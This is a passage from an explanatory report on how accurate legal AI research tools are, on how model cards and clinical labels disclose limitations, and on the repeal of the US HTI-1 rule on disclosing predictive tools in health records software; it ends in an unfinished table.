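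LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis released a second-generation tool after the test and said its promise was "not perfection", only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. That promise is more modest, but a law firm still can't learn from it how often the text beside the link is wrong.

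### Where error rates stand now

The 2024 figures are too old to describe the current products. LLRX notes that the test predates both Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025, and LexisNexis's Protégé. Firms can find little in later tests to replace those figures.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared four products with lawyers on 200 research questions. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four scored higher than the lawyers but struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions. However, the results include none of the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Thomson Reuters runs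 its own tests, and *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Firms choosing between products still need results from independent testers.

Other researchers have measured error rates in language models and in research systems they built themselves. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also include more citations per document and cite more obscure cases, so checking a document takes longer.

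*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code, and counted the answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such a claim in 20% of its data protection answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst rate was 48%. The 8% may be too low, because a narrower count that included only contradicted claims gave a higher figure of 17%. Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's rate on data protection questions from 20% to 36%, so a firm can't judge a product just by the model inside it. Only three of the 317 questions depended on jurisdiction or date, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the systems handle these two distinctions, which are among those lawyers care about most.

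*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six language models on 5,314 questions, each containing a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model had to choose the holding for which the court cited that case. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the original questions, where the right answer was always available. A firm that saw only that score wouldn't know how the model behaves when the right authority is missing. Most of the models were small, inexpensive, and run at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

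A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when it matched that of a much cheaper model designed to give a probability for each option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, but raised the share sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Liu and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 with access to legal databases, and it caught 84% of the citation errors they had planted in legal documents. Judging from the reported scores, only about 41% of the errors it flagged were real. That share would be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer. The checker caught 53% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are often not freely available.

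These results suggest that invented cases are now the smaller problem. None of the 2026 tests gives an error rate for the current Lexis or Westlaw products.

### What courts expect of lawyers

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, whatever tool they use. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some version, require lawyers to be competent and to reasonably supervise non-lawyers' work. New York's bar association adds a duty to understand the "benefits, risks and ethical implications" of the tools lawyers use. In 2026, the State Bar of California proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

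Magesh and colleagues argue that these duties put lawyers in a difficult position, because no legal AI company had published enough information for them to understand a particular tool's risks. A lawyer could check every statement by hand and lose much of the time the tool saves, or use the tool without knowing where it tends to fail.

Many people still don't check. Demir cites a public database by Damien Charlotin that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Some involve no invented cases, and in 933 someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. The database also includes people who represented themselves, and many of the errors came from ordinary chatbots, so the count doesn't measure how often specialist tools fail.

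The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) did involve a specialist tool. A court-appointed lawyer filed briefs in a criminal appeal that staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. All the cited cases were real, but the judges couldn't find some of the quotations in any relevant authority. The briefs also misstated two holdings, according to the opinion extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. One brief claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement in an earlier case, but the court had upheld it.

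Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the court removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and that he should not have left the checking to staff. The available accounts don't establish which errors came from CoCounsel and which from the people using it. But a reversed holding is the kind of mistake Magesh and colleagues had documented in Westlaw's earlier tool, and a vendor's promise that citations are real would not have prevented it.

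The law firm Kegler Brown compares Farris with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same spring and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a failure to do so.

### MERCI Cards

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, October 2026) proposes a standard record for organisations that repeatedly test and revise a language model system. The name is short for Model-Evaluation-Rubric-Iterate, and the idea comes partly from model cards, which describe a single model's purpose and limits. The team responsible fills in a new card after each round of testing, including rounds that end without a release.

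The card lists the model, its instructions, any background material it received, and the criteria for scoring its output. It also records the alternatives the team considered, the scores from an AI judge and from human reviewers, how far the reviewers agreed, and whether the team decided to release the system. The team has to give its reasons for each decision.

The release rule guards against misleading averages. With J and H as the judge's and the reviewers' scores, bars for averages over all criteria, d for a single criterion and δ for the minimum scores, a team releases the system only if

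J̄ ≥ δ_J and H̄ ≥ δ_H, and J_d ≥ δ_J,d and H_d ≥ δ_H,d for every d

A high average can't make up for failure on one criterion. The team should choose the minimums before seeing the scores, so that it can't adjust them to fit the result.

Komarla and Szymanski applied the method to Redo.io, a nonprofit that Komarla founded. It helps defence lawyers in California challenge convictions and sentences by showing racial disparities. Conventional software calculates the statistics, and a language model writes a report explaining them. In the second round of testing, an AI judge scored each of 30 reports 15 times, and three experts scored them independently, on a scale from 0 to 1.

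| Criterion | AI judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the statistical methods and explains disagreements | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| States the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Average of all nine criteria | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The team had not set minimum scores in advance, although its own method required it. With a minimum of 0.80 for every criterion, the system would have failed despite its average of 0.92. The experts' scores were also hard to use because their agreement was 0.08, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This measure can be low simply because nearly all the scores are high, but the experts clearly differed on how well the reports compared methods. The team concluded that its criteria were ambiguous and decided to revise the system instead of releasing it.

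A MERCI Card could still miss a blind spot. Its minimums apply to qualities of the output, such as whether a report states its limits, and each quality's score is an average over all the reports. The method assumes that the inputs are similar enough for averaging to make sense. If reports about one county were much worse than the rest, the average might hardly change. For a legal research tool, the team would have to score questions about overruled cases, for example, separately.

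Komarla and Szymanski also acknowledge that the attorneys and advocates these systems are meant to help "cannot readily read a MERCI Card" to judge whether a system is ready for use. They recommend adding a plain summary because many entries require familiarity with the mathematical notation. The requirement that an attorney review every report before filing it appears in the last row of the Redo.io card, well below the entry for "ordinal Krippendorff's α".

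## Model cards and what they say about limitations

A model card is a short structured document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and what its limitations are. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish one with every model they release. They were reacting to failures that came to light only after systems were in use, such as commercial face recognition that made more errors on darker-skinned women.

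### From Google's card to a clinical label

The original model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, of which two matter most for blind spots. Under "Factors", the developer lists the characteristics of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. Under "Quantitative Analyses", it reports results for each tested group and for combinations such as older men, with margins of error where possible.

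Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting as relevant, but tested only gender and age, because their photo collection had no labels for the rest. The card's results show that the program often saw smiles on older men who weren't smiling. Its last section, on caveats, states that race and skin type are missing.

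Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon.

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University developed a version of the model card for doctors. A team had built a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care earlier with high-risk patients. Someone then asked whether the model could also help decide who gets an intensive care bed.

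*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* includes a fact sheet that warns against using Duke's model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. The Duke team included this warning because an older model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the older model's score to allocate beds might have turned them away. The warning is useful because it names a specific decision that a doctor might otherwise have made with Duke's score.

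The "Model Facts" label fits on one page and imitates the labels on medicines. Sendak and colleagues give an example for a sepsis model. It warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. They include the AUC but consider it no help to a clinician who has just received an alert.

The current template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), adds the items that a US rule required for predictive tools in health records software. Its results table has columns for how common the condition is and for positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 60%. The rows separate the training data from local and external tests, but none covers a subtype of the disease. A hospital would learn about a blind spot only if the developer chose to describe it under "Warnings".

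### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has support from large US hospital systems and from companies that sell to them. It unveiled a draft "Applied Model Card" in October 2024 and released it for anyone to use in January 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. The format is still a draft, but developers already publish completed cards in CHAI's public registry.

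CHAI's draft model card (2024) has three fields for weaknesses. It comes with an example by Aidoc, whose program flags head scans with suspected bleeding so that a radiologist reads them sooner.

| Field | Aidoc's entry, in short | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases | Only for triage, and only by trained specialists | Whether any kind of patient or scan is unsuitable |
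| Known risks and limitations | False alarms and missed bleeds may cost radiologists time | How often the program misses a bleed, and which kinds |
| Known biases or ethical considerations | None | Which groups Aidoc tested |

The instructions make such answers easy to give. For out-of-scope uses, the developer should describe any tasks, situations or patients for which it advises caution, and provide "all known risks". A developer can meet the first request by restating the intended use, as Aidoc did. The instructions for biases repeat both requests word for word and never mention bias. The field for risks and limitations has no instructions, and none of the three fields requires a number.

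The word "known" also allows a developer that has tested nothing to truthfully write "None". Aidoc did test for differences by age, gender and location. It reports elsewhere on the card that it found no significant ones and had no data on race.

But the test was too small to support much confidence. It included 220 scans, and the reported sensitivity of 96.15% corresponds to 100 of 104 bleeds. If half the patients with bleeds were women and all four missed patients were among them, the program would have caught every bleed in men and 92% of those in women, and a standard exact test would still not have found the difference significant. The card also gives no results by type or size of bleed, which a hospital familiar with the earlier medical cases would look for. Since there were only four misses, Aidoc could have described each in a line.

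The card is decent by the field's standards. It gives the number of test scans and, unlike the Epic briefs in the Stanford study, a margin of error. CHAI notes that it was still reviewing the example against its own instructions.

The later version, Aidoc's *CHAI Applied Model Card*, is less informative about risks. The risk entry no longer mentions missed bleeds. It reminds clinicians to view the full images and refers them to a user guide, but the card's link for this material appears to lead to a customer login. The entry for biases is still "None". The card usefully excludes scans with motion blur, severe metal artefacts or an inadequate field of view, but it lists these exclusions under input data, so a hospital that read only the warnings would miss them. CHAI's registry presents this version as its completed example, so other developers are likely to copy it.

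CHAI's instructions contain one request that could reveal untested subgroups. In the section on fairness metrics, the developer should explain "what was and was not considered and why". In both versions, Aidoc's entry in that section is a link to a description of its methods.

### What audits found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of model cards, examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study then used software to search the cards for standard sections.

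| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 27.2% of limitations sections discussed the model's own limitations, or about one in 20 of all cards. That count includes technical points, such as the maximum length of text a model accepts. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that nobody should use the model for clinical diagnosis. Such a disclaimer protects the developer but doesn't help anyone find the cases on which the model fails. Liang and colleagues also found that evaluation sections tended to give scores for the whole test set.

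These figures are four years old, and many of the models were probably hobby projects. Newer audits suggest that developers now mention limitations more often, but seldom in detail. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards by whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. They also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a hospital comparing several models can't look up the same heading in each.

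Mamirov and colleagues then proposed a scoring system for documentation, under which several leading AI companies score about 80%. A company can score high without disclosing its model's blind spots, because the system has no item for limitations in general and gives only 3% of the points to out-of-scope uses and 3% to fairness and bias. Much of the rest concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

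*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 (75.2%) had some safety-specific content. This is not evidence of progress from the earlier 17.4%, because the newer study looked only at popular models and searched for safety keywords, so a single sentence about bias could count.

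Chae and colleagues criticise broad warnings such as "may generate harmful content", which leave out what the developer tested and how the model failed. They found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of such keywords in its card. That number depended more on which company made the model. An organisation therefore can't assume that a popular model is well documented.

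None of these audits gives the exact share of cards that describe a blind spot with a measured result, and they cover mostly general-purpose models, not hospital products. The closest evidence for hospitals is the Stanford study of Epic's briefs. Stanford HAI noted that most of the briefs didn't state whether Epic had tested for bias by race, ethnicity or sex.

### What clinicians asked for

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) draws on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024. The interviewees looked at a model card, a Model Facts label and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for scientific papers, all filled in for the same model.

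The AI experts were glad to see sections on limitations, but many complained that developers fill them in too vaguely. One reason was that developers without clinical training find it hard to judge which weaknesses are serious enough to report. A programmer may know that a model does worse on thin bleeds without knowing whether a thin bleed is an emergency. The experts wanted developers and clinicians to write the warnings together, and to look for likely misuses while testing prototypes.

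The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One, for example, wondered whether a model trained only on patients with cancer at one stage of spread would suit a patient at the next stage. They also wanted to know the model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they would use. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 isn't good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

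The AI experts and clinicians disagreed about how to deliver warnings. Some AI experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside its scope, but some clinicians thought this decision was theirs. One pointed out that a patient of 72 can be fitter than one in their sixties. They also disagreed about pop-up warnings, because clinicians already see so many. Clinicians expected colleagues to skip or forget written disclaimers.

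The model card was the least popular of the three formats and the first page of Model Facts the most popular, though nobody considered any of them sufficient. This ranking is weak evidence because everyone saw the formats in the same order. The researchers also deliberately varied the presentation, with bullet points in one format and running text in another, so the participants may have been reacting to the layout. In addition, all the clinicians worked at academic or specialist centres and had used AI before.

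Many clinicians said that they or their colleagues had no time to read about a model, while others wanted the details. The participants suggested a short summary with more information on demand. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety*. Their card would link to deeper layers of open, detailed information. They argue that developers should refine such cards through user testing and that the cards need to fit in with regulation. Layers can also hide a problem, as Aidoc's reference to its user guide shows, so the top layer should include any blind spot that could change what a doctor does.

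### Rewriting a vague limitation

A typical line on a model card is "Performance may vary across populations." It is true of every model, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between two products or decide which scans to check. Here is a more useful version for an imaginary program that flags bleeding on head scans. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

> The program often misses thin subdural bleeds (under 5 mm thick, between the brain and the skull). In our test it flagged 78 of 120, or 65% (95% confidence interval: 56% to 73%). It flagged 456 of 480 other bleeds, or 95% (93% to 97%). About 20 in every 1,000 emergency head scans show a thin subdural bleed, so we expect the program to miss about 7 patients per 1,000 scanned. Of the 42 patients whose thin bleeds it missed, 33 were over 65 and had had a head injury, so scans of such patients should not wait just because the program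 has not flagged them.

The number of missed patients comes from a short calculation:

missed per 1,000 = 1,000 × share of patients with the condition × (1 − sensitivity)

In this example, the program misses 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.35 = 7 thin subdural bleeds per 1,000 patients. Across the confidence interval, the range of sensitivities that the test results make plausible, the number is between 5 and 9. If another 80 patients per 1,000 have other bleeds, the program misses 5% of those, or 4. Thin subdural bleeds therefore make up a fifth of all bleeds but 7 of the 11 misses. A card that gave only the program's overall sensitivity of 89% would not show this.

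The statement gives the frequency and the sensitivity separately so that a hospital can substitute its own numbers. A hospital that treats many elderly people after falls might see 40 thin subdural bleeds per 1,000 scans. It should then expect the program to miss about 14 of them, provided the program does equally well on its patients.

The advice has to depend on something staff know before anyone reads the scan, such as the patient's age and injury. "Take care with thin subdural bleeds" would be useless, because nobody knows that a patient has one until the scan is read. Because 33 of the 42 missed patients fitted the description, following the advice should get five or six of the seven read without delay. The hospital also needs to count how many of its scans the advice covers, because if it covers most of them, the program will save little time.

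A developer with less data can still write such a statement. If its model had flagged 8 of only 12 thin subdural bleeds, the same count as for triple-negative cancers in the German mammography study, the developer could expect 2 to 13 missed patients per 1,000. That range is too wide for planning staff time, but it would give a hospital good reason to ask for more testing before buying.

### Whether a list of gaps misleads

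One objection to specific warnings is that readers may infer nothing else is wrong. A radiologist who reads that the program misses thin subdural bleeds may trust it more on everything else. A more precise warning looks more like the result of a thorough search, but no search is complete, as Plumb and colleagues showed in tests on planted blind spots.

A list of known limitations can seem complete when it isn't, though the entry "Known biases: None" suggests completeness far more strongly. The developer can reduce this risk by also listing what it tested without finding a problem and what it didn't test. For the imaginary program, the card could add: "Bleeding within the brain tissue: flagged 190 of 200. Not tested: children, and patients who have had brain surgery. A radiologist reviewed all 66 missed scans for other patterns." Readers can then see the limits of what the developer knows.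 Mitchell and colleagues' original format already had room for this, since it listed relevant factors and tested factors separately.

This answer works better for a hospital's purchasing committee than for a nurse or radiologist mid-shift, who may see only the main warning. A longer card also has drawbacks. Chae and colleagues discuss the argument that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, a description that fits the companies they have in mind but not most hospital staff. Only experiments on end users can settle whether a warning about one kind of case makes people careless about the rest.

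### Why developers stay vague

Developers also have commercial reasons to say little. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time, can reveal a company's methods to competitors and brings little reward when buyers can't check it. A company that tests 20 subgroups for blind spots and reports one bad result also looks worse than a competitor that tested none.

The worry about trade secrets is the weakest of these. A result such as "flagged 78 of 120" reveals nothing about a model's design or training data. Writing a card also takes little time once the tests exist. When Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, each took about 40 minutes. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models without new cards. This suggests documentation attracts users, though not that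 disclosing a serious weakness does.

Buyers also have an interest in better cards. In CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), leaders of 15 health systems reported spending between two weeks and two months evaluating a single AI product, much of it dealing with missing documents and making repeated requests to the vendor. Nabla, which makes clinical AI, found that most of the information for its card already existed and "just wasn't formal". CHAI has a stake in promoting its own card, and Nabla supports the registry. Still, a vendor that wants a quick sale has good reason to complete the card.

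Vendors have much less reason to fill in the limitations field of a model card candidly than to fill it in at all. The card saves time as long as every field has an answer, and "None" is an answer. Hospitals could change this by sending every vendor the same list of subgroups and asking for the number of cases and the sensitivity in each. A vendor that had tested nothing would have to return an empty column, and would no longer look better than a competitor that had tested 20 subgroups and found one problem.

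## The US disclosure rule for hospital software and its repeal

From January 2025, a US federal rule reduced how much of this hospitals had to ask for themselves. It required companies that sell health records software to fill in 31 items of information, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied with it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued the rule, known as HTI-1. On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes the requirement in late December. Much of the argument over the repeal was about whether anyone had read the attributes.

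### What developers had to state

ONC runs a certification programme for health records software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to an ONC report cited in the California Attorney General's letter opposing the repeal (California Department of Justice, 2026).

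HTI-1 defined a predictive tool broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a guide for clinicians, gives examples including sepsis alerts, predictions of who will miss an appointment, and language models that write clinical notes. For tools that apply fixed rules, such as a reminder based on a screening guideline, HTI-1 required a shorter list of 13 attributes.

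The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* sorts the 31 attributes into nine categories.

| Category | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Intervention details | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | The intended use and the intended patients |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Known risks and limitations, and uses to avoid |
| Development inputs | The training data, and inputs such as race or sex |
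| Fairness process | How the developer dealt with possible bias |
| External validation | How the tool did on data from elsewhere, and who tested it |
| Performance measures | How accurate and fair the tool was in tests |
| Ongoing maintenance | How the developer or hospital would monitor the tool |
| Update schedule | How often the developer would update it |

A developer would normally disclose a blind spot under "cautioned out-of-scope use". CHAI's draft card has similar fields, and Aidoc wrote very little in them. ONC accepted "unknown" for some attributes, though it advised clinicians to treat missing information as a sign of the tool's quality.

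None of the nine categories requires results by disease subtype or performance before a doctor suspects the disease. Epic's sepsis brief also omitted the latter. The rule guaranteed a place to report a known blind spot but did not require anyone to look for one.

Developers had to keep the entries up to date, and their software had to let users open, add to and change them. Each hospital decided which staff got access, and could exclude all its nurses and doctors. ONC's guide urged clinicians to ask their leaders and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!", but the programme did not require anyone to read them.

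The rule also required developers to analyse and reduce risks to the validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy of each predictive tool they supplied. They needed policies on how they acquired, managed and used data, and had to publish a summary of these practices. These requirements could protect patients even if nobody read the summary, because developers had to examine each tool and act on what they found.

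### Tools outside the rule

Certified developers had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of their own products. If a hospital built a model itself or bought one from another company, the records software had to provide the 31 fields, but its developer could leave them blank. Hospital staff could fill them in if the other company provided the information.

This left out much of the AI described so far. Under HTI-1, a hospital received no source attributes for a stroke detection program it bought directly from an imaging company, or for a public chatbot its doctors consulted in a browser. The rule did cover a language model inside the records software if the records company supplied it.

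Two sepsis alerts with the same accuracy and the same weaknesses could therefore come with very different paperwork, depending on who sold them. But the rule also covered tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate as medical devices, including administrative ones. The California letter describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that the clinic could double-book those slots. The clinic double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often than others. A medical device regulator is unlikely to review a tool like this, but HTI-1 required a records company that supplied one to say how it had tested the tool for fairness.

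### From proposal to repeal

ONC proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the requirement took effect. It planned to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, including the one that contained the AI requirements. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and keeps 39. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls this a significant retreat from the sweeping overhaul ONC first proposed.

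ONC went ahead with the repeal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule ends the requirements to display source attributes, manage risk, and keep both under review. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of records software, welcomed the final rule in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations.

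The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost. ONC expects net savings of $108.1 million a year, indefinitely, and discounts future savings at 7% a year, which gives about $1.54 billion in today's money (108.1 million / 0.07).

### ONC's reasons

ONC explained its reasons most fully in the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025). It argued mainly that its own forecast had not come true. When it adopted HTI-1, it expected hospitals to use the attributes to choose more accurate AI. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would switch to models that catch more cases.

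For that to happen, developers had to publish useful figures, and someone at the hospital had to read them, compare them with another product's and persuade the hospital to change. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute since the start of 2025. It also had none that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a poor or untested algorithm, or to test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and their staff in deciding whether to use a tool.

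Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. This is plausible, since clinicians in the Dutch interviews described earlier expected colleagues to skip or forget written disclaimers.

ONC also said that certified developers had to document their predictive tools and manage the risks, while other companies selling similar AI did not. The EHR Association had called this "simply unacceptable" in an April 2025 letter. ONC had tried to encourage consistent requirements across the industry, but acknowledged that it lacked the authority to impose them. Under the rule, a developer that listed its sepsis model's weaknesses might have lost a sale to a company that didn't have to list any.

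The remaining reasons were about burden. Developers said the requirements were holding back innovation, and a presidential order of January 2025 had told agencies to review rules that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, adds that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Nonalgorithmic quotes a statement by ONC's head, Thomas Keane, that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". It also reports a further reason from the final rule, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

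If ONC was right about how little anyone used the attributes, its case for repeal is good. A required document that nobody opens costs money and may falsely reassure people who assume someone else has checked it.

### The readers the opponents had in mind

Opponents of the repeal mostly accept that a nurse in the middle of a shift won't read 31 attributes about an alert. They argue that the attributes were for the people who decide whether the hospital should use the tool. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, names procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees in his article for The Regulatory Review. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, similarly argues that transparency is generally meant to support a health system's own evaluation of AI, which can then inform the guidance it gives to staff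 (AMIA, 2026).

A single careful reader in such a role can affect many patients. If a committee of eight reads the entry for a sepsis alert and decides to raise the threshold, delay the purchase or test the model first, its decision may affect tens of thousands of hospital stays.

The California letter recalls a case in which a committee could have used this kind of information. Hospitals and insurers across the United States used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm was less likely to select them. Someone who read that the tool relied on costs could have asked whether costs measure need equally well for everyone, a question that a doctor who saw only the patient's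 score would have had little reason to ask.

This argument addresses ONC's point about busy clinicians but not its claim about use, which explicitly included administrators. To refute that claim, opponents would have to show that purchasing and safety staff opened the attributes, and the comments contain little evidence that they did. AMIA states that health systems request and review model cards from current and prospective vendors, including records companies, but gives no figures. It also concedes that doctors may not always look at the information, though it says they would be more likely to distrust a tool that didn't provide it.

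AMIA makes a stronger point when it questions how ONC looked for evidence. It asks what literature review or evaluation method ONC used, and how ONC monitored whether the requirement worked. The proposal doesn't describe a survey of hospitals or an analysis of software logs. For the claim about clinicians' time, it cites the letter from the EHR Association, whose members had to pay for compliance.

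A lack of public evidence suggests that hospitals didn't use the attributes only if use would probably have left a public trace. If a hospital committee read the entry for a sepsis model and decided against buying the model, no one outside the hospital would normally know. A year is also a short time for research to appear. Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, came out about four years after the model's release. In December 2025, ONC would probably have found the same lack of public evidence whether a few hundred committees had read the attributes or none had.

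The other objections to the repeal don't depend on who the readers were. ONC's evidence about unopened attributes doesn't bear on the risk management duty, which required developers to manage risks whether or not anyone read about it. The arguments about cost and unequal treatment do apply to that duty, but ONC gave no separate evidence that the duty had failed.

The California letter also points out that hospitals keep a legal duty that the attributes helped them meet. Rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care, require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. HTI-1 required records companies to state when their tools used such inputs as race and sex. After the repeal, hospitals must still try to identify these inputs, but the certification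 programme no longer requires companies to disclose them. This weakens ONC's argument that the discrimination rule can take over, because that rule puts the duty on hospitals, which have less information about the tools than the companies do.

The California letter answers the objection about unequal treatment by arguing that ONC's standards influence the whole industry, because so many hospitals use certified software, and that ONC shouldn't lower them to match the least regulated companies. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the rule, but it doesn't remove the unfairness. Craige would keep the attributes and publish them in a machine-readable form with a history of changes, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditation bodies could check them continuously. This would make the attributes easier to use but wouldn't extend them to companies outside the programme.

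### What hospitals did with the information they had

The best evidence in the comments on what hospitals do comes from California, where the Attorney General began an inquiry in August 2022 into how health care providers address racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. According to the initial findings summarised in the letter, many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had built its models, and reported that companies withheld important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data, or reported removing identifying details, but did not report checking whether the change affected bias.

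The letter doesn't say how many hospitals answered or how many reported each problem. The inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became compulsory, so it can't show whether they helped. It also concerned racial bias rather than subtypes of disease.

Even so, the findings suggest that hospitals could not easily manage without a disclosure rule. For years they had been free to demand details from their vendors, but many accepted assurances instead.

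The same findings also raise a problem for supporters of HTI-1, because developers fill in their own source attributes, so the entries are assurances too. A hospital that accepts "our tool is unbiased" in a sales meeting may accept the same sentence in a standard field. The format helps only if the answers are specific enough for a committee to check, such as "We tested 220 scans and had no data on race." In its letter, California acknowledges that cards with inadequate or misleading information are hard to use, and mentions a settlement between Texas and a health AI company that had made false claims about its products. California argues that such problems are a reason to keep and improve the requirement.

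Supporters also cite surveys. CHAI surveyed its members in March 2025 and received more than 150 responses, according to the California letter. About 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important, and support was particularly high for publishing a model's limitations and risks. AMIA cites a survey in which the American Medical Association asked doctors which information about AI they consider useful.

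| Information | Doctors who consider it useful |
|---|---|
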